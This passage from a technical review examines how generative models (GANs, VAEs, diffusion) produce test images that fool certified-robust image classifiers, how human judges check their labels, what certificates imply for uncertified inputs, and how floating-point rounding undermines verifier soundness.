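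*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) compares five test generators. One of them, DeepXplore, can brighten or darken all the pixels of an image uniformly. A script could do the same, but DeepXplore looks for changes that cause errors, so it produces perturbed test images. It does not limit the total change, and some of its images end up almost completely white or black, too far from the originals for a certificate with a small radius to cover.

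The last hard case involves a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generative model that compresses an image into a latent vector and reconstructs the image from it. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, start their VAE tests from reconstructed test images. The VAE generates the pixels, but the content and the label come from the test set, so a reconstruction is closer to a scripted corruption than to a plain sample. The corruption can be severe. An ImageNet classifier recognised only 14 of 100 reconstructed teddy bears. Once a search changes the latent vector, the image can differ so much from the original that the label no longer applies. The results are therefore best treated as searched inputs.

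### Searching for a latent vector

Song and colleagues leave the generator unchanged and search for a latent vector whose image fools the classifier. Their GAN includes a third network, the auxiliary classifier c, which learns to recognise the class of real and generated images. The search minimises a loss with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{fool}} + \lambda_1 L_{\text{near}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{class}}$$

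$$L_{\text{fool}} = -\log f\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

$$L_{\text{near}} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max\{|z_i - z_i^0| - s,\; 0\}$$

$$L_{\text{class}} = -\log c\big(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big)$$

Here y_source is the intended label, y_target is the wrong label the attacker wants, and f(y | x) is the probability the attacked classifier assigns to class y. The first term is 4.6 when the classifier assigns y_target a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when it assigns 90%.

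The second term keeps the latent vector close to a random starting point z⁰, because otherwise the search might arrive at the same image every time. Each of the m numbers in the vector can move by up to s without penalty. With s = 0.1, the value used for MNIST, a number that moves by 0.3 adds 0.2/m to the term. The third term is low when the auxiliary classifier still assigns the image to the intended class.

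Certificates rule out every wrong class, so Song and colleagues attack certified networks using a version of the first term that accepts any wrong class. Each attempt takes 100 steps, and if it fails, the search restarts from a new random point. Another variant also adds noise to the generated image, up to 0.3 per pixel on MNIST.

In all the MNIST experiments, the weight λ₂ was zero, so the auxiliary classifier did not help preserve the intended label during the search. The label's accuracy depended on how reliably the generator produced images of the intended class, helped by the penalty on moving far from a random starting point.

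Song and colleagues give a theoretical reason to think the classifier is wrong when it disagrees with the intended label. A generator turns a short latent vector into many pixels, while a classifier turns many pixels into a few scores. For a linear function with random, independent weights, they prove an upper bound on how much a small change to the input can alter the average output. The bound grows with the number of inputs, which suggests that classifiers are more fragile than generators. They acknowledge that the assumptions are strong. Because trained networks do not have independent random weights, and a higher upper bound does not prove that a function is more fragile, the human checks are much better evidence that the classifier is wrong.

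### Fine-tuning the generator

The 2019 method of Dunn and colleagues changes the generator's weights instead of searching for each image separately. They first train a conditional GAN in the usual way, then continue training with an extra term:

$$l_{\text{attack}} = f(\hat{x})_y - \max_{c \ne y} f(\hat{x})_c$$

For a generated image x̂, the margin is the score of the intended class y minus the highest score among the other classes. It is negative when the classifier predicts a different class.

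Adding this term to the ordinary GAN loss did not work. When they trained a GAN from scratch on both, the two terms came to push the weights in almost opposite directions. Starting from a trained GAN reduced the conflict, and they also combined the terms differently:

$$l_{\text{finetune}} = s(l_{\text{ordinary}})\cdot s(l_{\text{attack}} - \kappa), \qquad s(l) = \begin{cases} 1 + e^{l} & l \le 0 \\ 2 + l & l > 0 \end{cases}$$

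In this formula s is a function, unrelated to the allowance s above, and κ sets how confident the wrong answer should be. With κ = 0, the value they used, the second factor is 4 when the classifier is right by a margin of 2. It is 2 when the margin is zero and 1.05 when the classifier is wrong by a margin of 3. The factor never falls below 1, so making a clear error even clearer brings almost no benefit.

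The attack objective could still dominate training. When it did, nearly all the generated images fooled the classifier, but they looked unrealistic, and some may no longer have shown the intended class. Dunn and colleagues therefore used the combined loss in only about one in ten training steps on MNIST, and the ordinary GAN loss in the rest.

The trained generator needs no search. Dunn and colleagues estimate that it produces images 400 to 2,000 times faster than the method of Song and colleagues. Each image's label is the class requested from the generator, and only the ordinary GAN loss penalises the generator for producing something else. They accept images that look unrealistic as long as people can recognise the class.

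### Changing the generator's inner layers

A third method starts from a plain sample and alters the calculation that produces it. Dunn, Hanu and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Robustness to Context-Sensitive Feature Perturbations of Different Granularities*, add a small change p_i to the output of each layer g_i of the generator:

$$g_i'(a) = g_i(a) + \sigma_i \odot p_i$$

Here a is the output of the previous layer, σ_i lists how much each neuron in the layer typically varies, and ⊙ multiplies two lists number by number. The scaling keeps a change that is modest for one neuron from being too large for another with a much narrower range. Changes to early layers affect large features such as a building's shape, while changes to late layers affect details such as the texture of its bricks.

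The search adjusts all the p_i together until the classifier gives a wrong answer t, which the researchers pick at random in advance. It minimises

$$\ell = \max_j f(x)_j - f(x)_t$$

which reaches zero when t has the highest score. The combined Euclidean size of the changes starts with a limit of 1. After each step, the limit grows by 3% plus 0.1, so it is about 16 after 50 steps. Raising the limit gradually makes the search likely to find a fairly small change that works.

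The main experiments use BigGAN, a large conditional GAN trained on ImageNet. The intended label is the class requested from BigGAN, and the method assumes that a small change to the layers will not alter it. People check both parts of this assumption. The procedure for each image is as follows:

1. BigGAN generates an image of class y. The researchers skip it if the classifier does not answer y.
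2. The search finds a change that makes the classifier answer t.
3. Five people vote on whether the original image shows y. The researchers discard it if the majority says no.
4. Those who accepted the original vote on whether the altered image still shows y.

Dunn and colleagues also describe capping the size of the changes, which is cheaper because it needs no human judges. A low cap excludes some images that would have kept their class, while a high cap includes some that have lost it.

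### How people check the labels

The studies differ in how many people look at each image, what they can answer and how the researchers combine their answers.

| Study | People per image | Possible answers | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Song and colleagues | 5 | Any class, or "N/A" | Majority vote |
| Dunn and colleagues, 2019 | Not fixed; 100 judgements for each pair of intended and wrong labels | A class | Share of judgements that match |
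| Dunn and colleagues, 2020 | 5 | The intended class, something else, unclear, or nothing meaningful | Majority vote |
| Riccio and Tonella | 2 | A class, or outside the domain | Both must agree, otherwise the image is dropped |
| Maryam and colleagues | 2 | A class, or outside the domain | Both must agree, otherwise the image counts as a failure |

These rules can affect measured label validity as much as the images do. Suppose each person independently recognises the intended class 80% of the time. A majority of five will then accept about 94% of images, but two people will both accept only 64%. Label validity from different studies is therefore not directly comparable, although real judgements are less uniform than in this example, since some images are clear to everyone and others to nobody. The wording of the question may also matter. In the 2020 study, the judges saw the intended label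 and could look up pictures of that class, which probably made them more willing to accept a doubtful image than if they had been asked to name the class themselves.

Most of these judges came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. To guard against careless answers in the 2019 study, Dunn and colleagues admitted only workers with good records, mixed in images with known labels and set a minimum time per question. They rejected about 10% of the work because workers had not followed the instructions, but almost none for mislabelling the known images. Song and colleagues tested their procedure on real MNIST digits, and 99.6% of the majority votes were correct. Searched images were harder to label, and all five workers agreed on only about half of them.

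Much of the evidence concerns digits, partly because they are easier to label. Song and colleagues chose digits and the gender of faces because workers would find these less ambiguous than the CIFAR-10 classes.

### Label validity in the three original studies

Label validity is the share of generated inputs that people assign to the intended class. Song and colleagues report it as the success rate of their attack. Every image they showed people had already fooled the classifier, so the attack succeeded whenever people confirmed the intended label. For the Wong and Kolter network described earlier, this rate was 88.8% overall but only 57.3% for images meant to show the digit 1. The rate does not measure how often the network misclassifies plain samples.

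In a 2019 study, Dunn and colleagues checked whether generated images that fooled a certified network from Wong and Kolter matched their intended labels. With an unmodified GAN, 66% of the misclassified images matched, compared with 80% after fine-tuning.

The 66% applies only to misclassified images, which are a biased selection because a picture of the wrong digit is very likely to count as an error. The share of bad images in the GAN's whole output can be much lower than a third. Suppose a GAN produces 10,000 images, of which 200 do not show the intended class. If the classifier is wrong on 2% of the other 9,800, it makes 196 real errors. If it also disagrees with the intended label on 100 of the 200 bad images, there are 296 counted errors, of which 66% are real, while the GAN's overall label validity is 98%.

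The same reasoning may explain why fine-tuning helped. A fine-tuned generator produces many more images that really fool the classifier, so occasional bad images make up a smaller share of the counted errors.

Label validity also depends on the network under attack. People confirmed 90% of the labels when the generators were fine-tuned against a small standard network, compared with 80% when they were fine-tuned against the certified one. Riccio and Tonella similarly reported in earlier work that inputs that fooled a better classifier were more likely to be invalid. Counting errors without checking the labels could therefore exaggerate the failures of the stronger network.

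In their 2020 BigGAN study, Dunn and colleagues report averages over 16 experiments, one for each combination of four classifiers and four choices of layers. On average, people judged 192 unaltered images per experiment and rejected 53, so label validity was about 72%. These images were also selected, but in the opposite direction, because the researchers had already removed every image that the classifier did not assign to the intended class. The classifier had therefore agreed with the intended label on all 53 rejected images.

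The judges were not very consistent. The experiments reused the same random draws, so the four experiments on each classifier involved nearly the same unaltered images. For one adversarially trained classifier, people rejected 25% of images (39 of 158) in one experiment and 42% (69 of 164) in another. Differences of a few percentage points in label validity may therefore reflect only who was judging.

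### Later studies and diffusion models

An image can be recognisable and still have the wrong label. Riccio and Tonella therefore measure separately whether people can assign an image to any class in the domain, which they call validity, and whether a valid image keeps its original label. They recruited 220 people to judge images that came from five test generators and had fooled standard classifiers. One generator was the inner-layer method, which Dunn, Pouget and colleagues also presented in 2021 in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*.

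On MNIST, 99% of the images from the inner-layer method were valid, but only 54% of those kept their label, so about 53% of all its images matched the intended class. DLFuzz, which slightly alters the pixels of test images, produced only valid images, and 99% of them kept their label. Sinvad searches a latent space. When it was tested on photographs of house numbers, people found 90% of its images valid, but only 9% of those still showed the original digit.

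On ImageNet, all 20 images from the inner-layer method were valid and kept their label. This is limited evidence because the sample is small and every image was intended as a pizza. If the method's true success rate were 86%, all 20 images would still pass about one time in twenty.

Maryam and colleagues added diffusion models, which generate an image by starting from random noise and removing it step by step. They compared a VAE, a GAN and Stable Diffusion, a diffusion model that they trained further on each dataset. For each model, they took up to 100 starting images that a standard classifier labelled correctly. They varied the latent vectors at random, kept and recombined the variants that came closest to being misclassified, and stopped at the first error. The table shows how many of the misclassified images kept their intended label according to both judges, for the larger of the two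 step sizes tested.

| Images | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| House numbers | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

The diffusion model did worst on MNIST digits but far better than the others on CIFAR-10. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it was poorly suited to MNIST because it was originally trained on colour images. A more advanced generator therefore does not guarantee better labels, especially on the simple images used in most work on certified networks.

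Most of these figures are far below the 80% and 88.8% from the earlier work on certified networks. The stricter voting rule explains part of the gap. Stopping at the first error probably contributes too, because it leaves the image close to the boundary between two classes, where people may also be unsure.

Automated checks cannot yet replace human judges. Riccio and Tonella tested two programs that use a variational autoencoder (VAE) trained on the same images as the classifier. The VAE reconstructs images well if they are similar to its training data and badly otherwise, so a poor reconstruction suggests an invalid image. The programs' results matched human judgments 78% of the time on average. But they accepted every generated ImageNet image, including some that people found meaningless, and rejected many readable digits with a little noise in the background. They also do not check which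 class an image shows, so they would accept a clear three that was supposed to be a five.

### How wrong labels affect measured accuracy

Suppose researchers generate 1,000 images, and people assign 800 of them to the intended class. A classifier disagrees with the intended label on 300 of the 1,000, so its apparent accuracy is 70%. Researchers can measure its true accuracy only on the 800 images with correct labels.

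If all 200 badly labelled images are among the 300 counted errors, the classifier made 100 real errors on the other 800, so its accuracy on those is 87.5%. If none of them are, all 300 errors are real and the accuracy is 62.5%. Without further checks, the accuracy could be anywhere between these two figures.

The lower figure holds only if the classifier predicts a wrong label 200 times when that is also the intended label. This is plausible, because the BigGAN classifiers predicted the intended label for every image that people rejected.

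In general, let N be the number of images, v the share with correct labels and E the number of counted errors. The number of real errors R then satisfies

$$\max\{0,\; E - (1-v)N\} \;\le\; R \;\le\; \min\{E,\; vN\}$$

and the accuracy on correctly labelled images is 1 − R/(vN).

If the overall label validity is known, people need to check only the labels of the counted errors. If they confirm the label for 66% of the 300 counted errors, there are 198 real errors and the accuracy is about 75%. If they confirm 80%, there are 240 real errors and the accuracy is 70%, the same as the apparent accuracy. The apparent accuracy is correct only when labels are as reliable among the counted errors as among all the images.

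Wrong labels can also reverse a comparison between two classifiers. Suppose the first classifier has 300 counted errors on the 1,000 images and a second has 250. If all 250 of the second's errors are real but only 100 of the first's are, the first is more accurate on the 800 correctly labelled images, at 87.5% against 68.75%.

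## What a certificate implies for an input nobody certified

Certificates support a prediction about generated inputs only if those inputs lie inside certified balls and belong to the right class there. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. The network has certified accuracy c at radius ε. For a share c of real images, it therefore gives the correct class throughout the ball.
2. Every generated input has a real partner at most ε away, and the partners as a group are a fair sample of the real images.
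3. The two images in each pair belong to the same class.

The network's accuracy on the generated inputs is therefore at least c. Suppose there are 1,000 pairs, and 940 of the real images have certificates. Each of their generated partners lies in a ball where the network always predicts the real image's class, which is also the partner's class. The network is therefore right on at least 940 generated inputs, and it may be right or wrong on each of the other 60.

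In practice, some pairs will break a premise. Let h be the share of generated inputs without a valid partner, either because the partner is more than ε away or because it belongs to a different class. The network is right whenever the partner is valid and has a certificate, so

$$\text{accuracy} \;\ge\; \Pr(\text{valid partner with a certificate}) \;\ge\; c - h$$

If 100 of the 1,000 pairs are invalid, in the worst case all 100 involve certified images, which leaves 840 guaranteed correct answers. When h is as large as c, the bound guarantees no correct answers. The network may still do well, because it can classify inputs correctly far outside every certified ball.

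Wrong labels also add to h. If the generator produces a different class from the one requested, the pair counts as a mismatch even when the image is very close to a real one.

At radius zero, c is clean accuracy, and a pair is valid only if its two images are identical. The smallest possible h is then the total variation distance, and the bound becomes the classical result that Miller and colleagues recall. Certificates improve on that result when new images are close but not identical to old ones. Suppose a camera starts adding faint noise to every picture, at most 0.05 per pixel. Hardly any new picture is identical to an old one, so clean accuracy gives no useful guarantee. But every noisy picture is within 0.1 of its noiseless version, so h is zero at that radius, and accuracy on the noisy pictures is at least the value of c there.

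A larger radius makes partners easier to find but certificates rarer. The AD-CERT networks have a certified accuracy of 98.53% on MNIST at radius 0.1 and 93.98% at 0.3. The larger radius therefore gives a better guarantee only if it provides valid partners for at least another 4.55% of the generated inputs. The sampling error in certified accuracy matters less, at about half a percentage point either way when the accuracy is 94%.

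### Guarantees based on average distance

At a radius of 0.1, the c − h bound treats partners 0.11 apart the same as partners 0.9 apart. Guarantees for a shift from one source of images to another often use the Wasserstein distance instead. This is the average distance between partners, under the pairing that makes the average smallest:

$$W(P,Q) = \min_{\text{pairings}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[d(x, x')\big]$$

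Each real image x from the distribution P is paired with a generated image x′ from the distribution Q, and W is the average distance between paired images. At most a share W/ε of the pairs can be more than the certified radius ε apart. If both images in every pair have the same label, accuracy on the generated images is therefore at least c − W/ε, where c is the certified accuracy on the real images at radius ε. With W = 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the guaranteed accuracy is 10 percentage points below c.

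Kumar, Goldstein and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts*, prove a bound that needs no certificates for individual images. Their classifier adds random noise to each image once before the network sees it. Two images that are close together produce largely the same noisy images, and on those the network makes the same mistakes. Its accuracy can change only to the extent that the noisy images fail to overlap:

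$$\text{acc}_Q \;\ge\; \text{acc}_P - \mathrm{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

This version applies to normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ and to Euclidean distances. The error function, erf, rises from 0 towards 1 as the distance grows. With σ = 0.25, accuracy falls by at most 16 percentage points at an average distance of 0.1, and by at most 68 at an average distance of 0.5. Partners with different labels count as infinitely far apart, so the premise about labels holds whenever the Wasserstein distance is finite.

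Kumar and colleagues also certify accuracy under changes of colour, hue and brightness. They define the distance between two images as the size of the smallest such change that turns one into the other, or as infinite if no such change does. An image generated from scratch is not normally a recoloured copy of a real photograph, so this certificate gives no guarantee for it.

An earlier bound, from Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, limits the average loss instead of the accuracy. For n test images x_i with labels y_i, it states that every source within a Wasserstein distance ρ of the test set has an average loss of at most

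$$\gamma\rho + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{x}\big\{L(f_\theta(x),y_i)-\gamma\,d(x,x_i)\big\}$$

Moving an image incurs a penalty of γ times d, where d is usually the squared Euclidean distance between the original and altered images. For each test image, the formula finds the altered image whose loss exceeds its penalty by the most. If an attacker may move images by at most ρ on average, as measured by d, the average penalty is at most γρ. The average loss is therefore at most γρ plus the average of these maximum excesses.

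The usual loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct class. Every wrong answer has a loss of at least log 2, or about 0.69, so if the average loss is at most 0.1, the network is wrong on at most about 14% of inputs.

The method can reliably find the maximum only if the loss is smooth, which excludes ReLU networks, and the penalty on perturbations is large, which means a small ρ. In Sinha and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the condition that makes the search reliable held for 98% of the training images. Extending the guarantee from the test images to the distribution they came from adds another term, which they acknowledge may be too large for practical use where security is critical.

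Sinha and colleagues also show that limiting the average movement allows at least as much damage as limiting the movement of each image. If an attacker may move two images by 0.1 on average, the attacker can leave one alone and move the other by 0.2, which a certificate at radius 0.1 does not cover. Certifying every image at radius ε therefore does not guarantee accuracy on every source within a Wasserstein distance of ε.

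### How far generated digits are from real ones

All these bounds are useful only if generated images are close to real ones. Dunn and colleagues measured some such distances in 2019 to check that their generator was not copying its training data. They picked ten generated digits that looked similar to training images and compared each with the whole MNIST training set.

| Way of measuring distance | Nearest training image | Typical size of an adversarial change |
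|---|---|---|
| Number of pixels that differ | 508 of 784 | below 40 |
| Sum of all differences | 22.8 | below 5 |
| Euclidean norm | 3.28 | about 1.5 |
| Maximum norm | 0.838 | about 0.1 |

The distance of 0.838 is more than eight times the radius of 0.1 that Wong and Kolter trained their network for, and nearly three times 0.3, the larger of the usual radii. Ten images are a small sample, and they came from generators tuned to fool a classifier. But Dunn and colleagues chose digits that looked like training images, which probably made the distances shorter than in a random selection.

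Similar digits are far apart in the maximum norm. If the Euclidean distance of 3.28 were spread evenly over all 784 pixels, each would differ by about 0.12. But shifting a stroke one pixel to the left changes some pixels along its edge from black to white, which makes the maximum-norm distance nearly 1.

The bound from Kumar and colleagues uses the Euclidean norm, but it does not help here either. If generated digits were an average distance of 3.28 from their partners, the bound would guarantee nothing for noise with σ = 0.25. With σ = 1, accuracy could still fall by 90 percentage points, and noise that strong would make most digits unreadable.

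The premise about labels is better supported, at least for images that are close together. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) measured the smallest maximum-norm distance between images of different classes.

| Images | Typical radius | Between two training images | Between a test and a training image |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
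| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| House numbers | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| ImageNet, selected classes | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The house numbers and the ImageNet photographs included a few exceptions, mostly duplicates and very noisy images. Yang and colleagues also caution that these are distances between images in the datasets, and that the source could produce closer pairs too rare to appear in them.

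A generated digit within 0.1 of a seven from the training set is at least 0.637 from every training image of another digit, so it is very likely a seven too. A distance of 0.838 gives no such assurance, because some training images of different digits are closer together than that.

### Why a near neighbour is not a match

Accuracy on generated inputs could be far below c even if every input were close to some test image, because many of them might have the same neighbour. Suppose that 9,400 of 10,000 test digits have certificates, and a generator produces only slight variations on the other 600. The network could then misclassify every generated digit, even though each has a near neighbour. The second premise therefore requires the partners to be a fair sample. A generator that produces some styles of handwriting too often causes a milder version of the same problem.

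Pairing can be avoided by counting the generated inputs that lie within ε of a certified image of the same class. Their share is a lower bound on accuracy for any value of c. When the ten digits from Dunn and colleagues are compared with the training images, that share is zero at both usual radii.

The nearest real image may also belong to the wrong class. Park, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Feature Alignment*, gave each test image the label of its nearest training image in the maximum norm. The label was wrong for 21% of MNIST digits and 82% of CIFAR-10 photographs. (Their table labels these figures as accuracy, but their text treats them as error rates, which is much more plausible.) The method can fail because two images of the same class may be further apart than two images of different classes, and can even be 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible.

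These error rates also imply a minimum distance between many test images and the training set. Yang and colleagues report that no MNIST test digit is closer than 0.812 to a training image of another class. The nearest training image has the wrong class for 21% of test digits, so those digits are at least 0.812 from every training image. By the same reasoning, at least 82% of CIFAR-10 test photographs are 0.220 or more from every training photograph, and 0.220 is seven times the radius of 8/255. A distance of 0.838 is thus not unusual for a new digit, whether a person or a generator produced it.

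The distance of 0.838 therefore does not refute the second premise, which concerns all the images that the real source could produce. Training and test digits come from practically the same source, so h between their sources should be close to zero. Yet pairing the test digits with actual training digits at radius 0.3 would leave at least 21% without a partner. Generated digits might also have close partners among the real digits that nobody has collected.

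But this also means that measured distances cannot confirm the premise, even when it is true. Anyone who applies the c − h bound to images generated from scratch has to assume a value for h. Researchers do not need this assumption for new real digits, even though these may be far from every old one, because the test set is a random sample from the same source and they can rely on clean accuracy.

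Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that a radius is hard to interpret without knowing where other images lie. A ball of radius 2 might contain every other image in a dataset or none of them. Some certificates measure changes in a generator's own variables instead of pixels, so different images count as close.

### Certifying the generated input itself

Running the verifier on each generated input, as Wong and Kolter do with unlabelled images, avoids the need for a partner. But as they point out, such a certificate proves only that the classifier's answer stays the same around that input, not that the answer is correct.

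Suppose a generator produces an image of a seven and the network classifies it as a one. A certificate then proves that the network would also classify every image within ε as a one.

Cullen and colleagues argue that a certified radius is only a minimum distance to the nearest image that the network classifies differently. Researchers often describe it as a minimum distance to the nearest adversarial example, but the certificate is the same whether or not the network is right about the original image. If the network is right, an image it classifies differently may be an adversarial example, but if it is wrong, the different answer may be the correct one.

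A classifier can have a certified radius at every possible image and still be wrong about most of them. For example, a randomised classifier might ignore the image and name the same class 75% of the time. Under the smoothing formula given earlier, with σ = 0.25, every possible image then gets a certified radius of about 0.17. If the classifier always named that class, the radius would be unlimited. With ten equally common classes, that class is correct for only 10% of images in either case.

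This classifier has a certificate for every image, but its certified accuracy is only 10%. If every generated input had a valid partner, the c − h bound would guarantee an accuracy of 10%, which is exactly what this classifier achieves, so the example is consistent with the bound. But it shows that a certificate on an unlabelled input does not imply that the classifier's answer is correct.

If people have already checked the label of a generated input, comparing that label with the network's answer shows whether the answer is right, without any inference from a certificate. The certificate only adds information about neighbouring images.

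Useful networks can also produce certificates for wrong answers. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, found images that received such certificates from several kinds of certified network, including CIFAR-10 networks trained with CROWN-IBP. They altered photographs smoothly, such as by making some areas lighter or darker. The changes were hard to notice but too large for a certificate on the original photograph to cover. An ordinary attack can stop as soon as the answer changes, but theirs continued until the network also gave the wrong answer for every nearby image. The certificates were valid. Because the researchers searched for these images, their results do not show how often a sample drawn without such a search would get a certificate for a wrong answer.

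Certificates might still be a useful sign of correct answers if wrong answers usually had smaller radii. Cullen and colleagues consider this possible, because adversarial examples tend to lie near a boundary between classes, but they note that no theory supports it. They also accept that a certificate can improve security without making a network completely secure, but worry that the word "guarantee" will lead people to neglect other safeguards. Their argument is mainly about attackers. Whether certified answers on plain samples are right more often than other answers is an empirical question that the constant classifier does not settle.

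### Rounding errors in the running network

The argument has another gap, even for the certified test images. The proof applies to a network that calculates with exact real numbers, but a computer rounds after almost every step.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, show how much the order of floating-point operations can matter. The common 64-bit format cannot represent 2⁵³ + 1, so a computer rounds it to 2⁵³ and calculates 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ as 0. Subtracting first, as in 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1, gives the correct result, 1. The same happens at 2²⁴ in the 32-bit format. Different software and hardware add numbers in different orders, and the order can even change between runs when several processors share the work.

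Existing verifiers account for rounding only to ensure that their bounds hold for the network computed in exact arithmetic. Szász and colleagues prove that interval bounds computed with one order of operations can exclude a result that the running network produces with another. Verifying in exact arithmetic would not help, because the running network would still round. The bounds are reliable if the verifier uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding rules as the running network.

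To test verifiers in practice, researchers added hidden switches to one of Wong and Kolter's digit classifiers, which had been trained for radius 0.1. One switch used the result of a sum to detect which of two number formats the network was running in, and made it give wrong answers in one of them. The network classified 98.11% of test digits correctly in one format and 0.11% in the other. Other switches responded to the order of addition. With the same software on a graphics processor, one network with such a switch scored 0.11% when it processed one image at a time and 98.11% when it processed ten.

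Szász and colleagues then ran ten verifier configurations on the first 100 test images. No configuration reliably detected the number-format switch or the most difficult order switch, though all detected the easiest order switch. The most difficult order switch never changed the answers in any of the eight environments they tried, so the danger remained theoretical for that network.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already found examples showing that two verifiers were unsound. According to Szász and colleagues, that attack works only if the verifier and the running network use different precision.

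The altered networks are evidence about sabotage and do not show that ordinary certified networks have false certificates. Rounding normally changes the scores very little, so it can change an answer only when two classes are almost tied. Such cases exist, and Szász and colleagues mention other researchers who produced adversarial inputs just by changing the order of operations. Szász and colleagues do not offer a verifier that solves the problem, but they expect one would need strong assumptions about the computer that runs the network, such as a fixed order of operations.

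The bound on accuracy can include this gap as well. If d is the share of generated inputs on which the running network and the exact network give different answers, then

$$\text{accuracy of the running network} \;\ge\; c - h - d$$

d is probably negligible compared with h if the network comes from a trusted source, but the certificates put no limit on d if someone may have tampered with the network.

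## Inputs searched for to fool a certified network

In 2018, Song and colleagues used a generator to produce 10,000 misclassified images for each of two certified digit classifiers. People confirmed the intended label for 88.8% of the images made against one network and 86.6% of those made against the other. A network can therefore have certificates for 94% of the MNIST test set and still misclassify thousands of recognisable digits. The percentages describe only images that the networks misclassified, so they are not error rates.

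The 88.8% applies to Wong and Kolter's network, which misclassifies 1.80% of unmodified test digits. Projected gradient descent with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel raises the error to 4.11%, and 5.82% of the test digits have no certificate for changes of that size.

The 86.6% applies to a smaller network with one hidden layer, which Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang presented in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their verifier limits how steeply a margin can change. If the absolute slopes of the margin against class j never add up to more than B_j, then every image x′ within radius ε of x satisfies

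$$m_j(x') \ge m_j(x) - \varepsilon B_j$$

For example, with ε = 0.1 and B_j = 20, the correct class must lead class j by more than 2. The verifier computes B_j by solving a semidefinite program, a convex optimization problem over matrices. The result depends only on the network's weights, so one calculation for each pair of classes works for every image.

This network misclassifies 4.2% of unmodified test digits. Projected gradient descent at radius 0.1 raises the error to about 16%, and 35% of the digits have no certificate. The share without a certificate depends heavily on the verifier. Wong and Kolter's linear bounds leave 99% of the digits without one on the same network.

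The table shows the percentage of misclassified images whose intended label people confirmed, for each intended digit.

| Intended digit | Wong and Kolter | Raghunathan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.2 | 90.8 |
| 1 | 57.3 | 48.3 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 86.7 |
| 3 | 94.0 | 93.7 |
| 4 | 93.7 | 94.7 |
| 5 | 89.6 | 85.7 |
| 6 | 95.7 | 93.4 |
| 7 | 81.4 | 80.8 |
| 8 | 96.3 | 96.8 |
| 9 | 93.5 | 95.0 |
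| All | 88.8 | 86.6 |

Both networks have their lowest figures for the digits 1 and 7, although their designs and certificates differ. The generator may have been worse at drawing these digits. Alternatively, both networks may have made fewer real errors on them, so that badly drawn images made up a larger share of the total.

### What the success rates measure

Song and colleagues call these figures success rates and write that "88.8% of our samples are able to fool this defense". But all 10,000 images fooled the network. The 88.8% is the share of those images with valid labels, and it leaves out failed searches.

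Song and colleagues list the 88.8% next to the 5.8% of digits that lack a certificate, but the two figures measure different things and have different denominators.

| Figure for Wong and Kolter's network | Out of | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 4.11% | Real test digits | Digits misclassified under attack at radius 0.1 |
| 5.8% | Real test digits | Digits without a certificate at radius 0.1 |
| 88.8% | Generated digits that the network misclassified | Digits whose intended label people confirmed |

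Song and colleagues report the share of misclassified images whose label people confirmed (v = 88.8%), but not the share of all searches that end with a misclassified image (q). The share of searches that find a real error is qv, which is about 80% if q is 90% but 0.9% if q is 1%.

Even qv would not be directly comparable to the 5.8%, which is a proven upper limit on errors within a fixed radius. The search has no fixed radius and only penalises large moves from its starting point.

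The success rate can be a misleading measure of a network's weakness. The network of Raghunathan and colleagues lacks a certificate for six times as many test digits as Wong and Kolter's, yet the success rate against it is slightly lower.

None of the confirmed errors contradicts a certificate. They mean only that each of the roughly 8,880 misclassified images is more than 0.1 from every certified test digit of its class.

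### Results with fine-tuned generators

In 2019, Dunn and colleagues found label validity of 80% for Wong and Kolter's network and 90% for an ordinary one. These figures also cover only misclassified images. They drew images from each fine-tuned generator until they had 200 misclassified ones for each combination of intended digit and wrong answer, or until 100 seconds had passed.

The certified network's lower label validity does not show that it is harder to fool, because label validity doesn't measure how often a network is fooled. Suppose 1,000 images from one generator fool an ordinary network 100 times, and 90 of those 100 images have correct labels. Another 1,000 images, from a generator tuned against the certified network, fool it 500 times, and 400 of those 500 have correct labels. Label validity is 90% and 80%, as in the study, but the certified network makes more than four times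 as many real errors. With different fooling rates, the certified network could make fewer real errors at the same two percentages.

Dunn and colleagues call their 80% roughly comparable to the 88.8% from Song and colleagues. The two groups' different voting rules may explain part of the gap.

Dunn and colleagues also generated about 20,000 misclassified images for each of four other certified networks. Two of the networks had certified accuracies of 97.1% and 96.4% at radius 0.1, and the other two had 60.1% and 58.4% at radius 0.3. Because of the cost, they did not have people check the labels, so the number of real errors is unknown.

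### Comparison with large pixel changes

An attacker can also fool a certified network by making larger pixel changes than the certificate covers. Song and colleagues tested this with projected gradient descent, raising the limit on pixel changes until the success rate was similar to that of their own method. A limit of 0.31 gave a success rate of 86.0% against the network of Raghunathan and colleagues, and a limit of 0.2 gave 83.5% against Wong and Kolter's.

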